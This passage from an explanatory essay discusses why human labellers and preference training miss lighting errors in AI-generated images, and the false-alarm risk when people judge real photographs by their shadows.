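Human labels probably undercount errors in the direction of light, even when labellers agree, because they can miss the same false shadow. In a preliminary test by Ostrovsky and colleagues, people who weren't told to check the light did no better than chance, which suggests that auditors should give labellers that instruction. More viewing time should also help. A program that draws lines from shadows to objects is better than the eye for checking exact directions. Labellers are better suited to spotting large conflicts of brightness,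 such as a dark pavement under a noon sky.

The same weakness affects training. Developers can improve an image model by showing people pairs of pictures and training it to produce more of what they prefer. Suppose a share $p$ of raters notice a lighting error and choose the correct picture. The others choose on colour or composition, and pick the correct picture with probability $r$. It then wins with probability

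$$P = p + (1-p)\,r$$

If 20% of raters notice the error and the others are indifferent, so that $r$ is 0.5, the correct picture wins 60% of the time and training slowly favours accurate light. If the wrong picture is more attractive and $r$ falls to 0.3, the correct one wins only 44% of the time, and training rewards the error even though everyone who noticed it voted against it. At that value of $r$, about 29% of raters would have to notice the error before the correct picture started to win.

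People usually chose the more accurate picture in Küchler and colleagues' lamp test, so real preferences contain some information about light. But none of these studies trained a model on such choices and measured the lighting in its images before and after.

Replacing human observers with a standard measure of image quality may not help. Giroux (2024), in *Towards a Perceptual Evaluation Framework for Lighting Estimation*, asked observers to judge scenes rendered under estimated lighting and found that most of the common measures did not match their judgments. A learned combination of measures matched them better. However, a measure designed to match human judgments will tend to miss errors that people miss, so a developer who wants physically correct lighting also needs a physical test.

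### False alarms on real photographs

People who check the lighting to spot fakes risk mistaking real photographs for generated ones. Real scenes can contain several lamps, a camera flash or sunlight reflected from windows, and any of these can make shadows fall in different directions. Photographs taken at dusk could also look suspicious.

Even a moderate rate of false alarms matters when most pictures are real. If one in ten of a website's pictures were generated, and visitors did as well as Kamali and colleagues' participants, then out of 1,000 pictures they would flag 76 of the 100 generated ones and 234 of the 900 real ones. About three-quarters of the flagged pictures would be real. These rates describe overall judgements, and none of the studies measured how often people wrongly reject a photograph because of its light.

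Kamali and colleagues cite a false accusation from politics, Donald Trump's 2024 claim that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Checking who took a photograph and whether others recorded the same event can settle such a case without judging the shadows.
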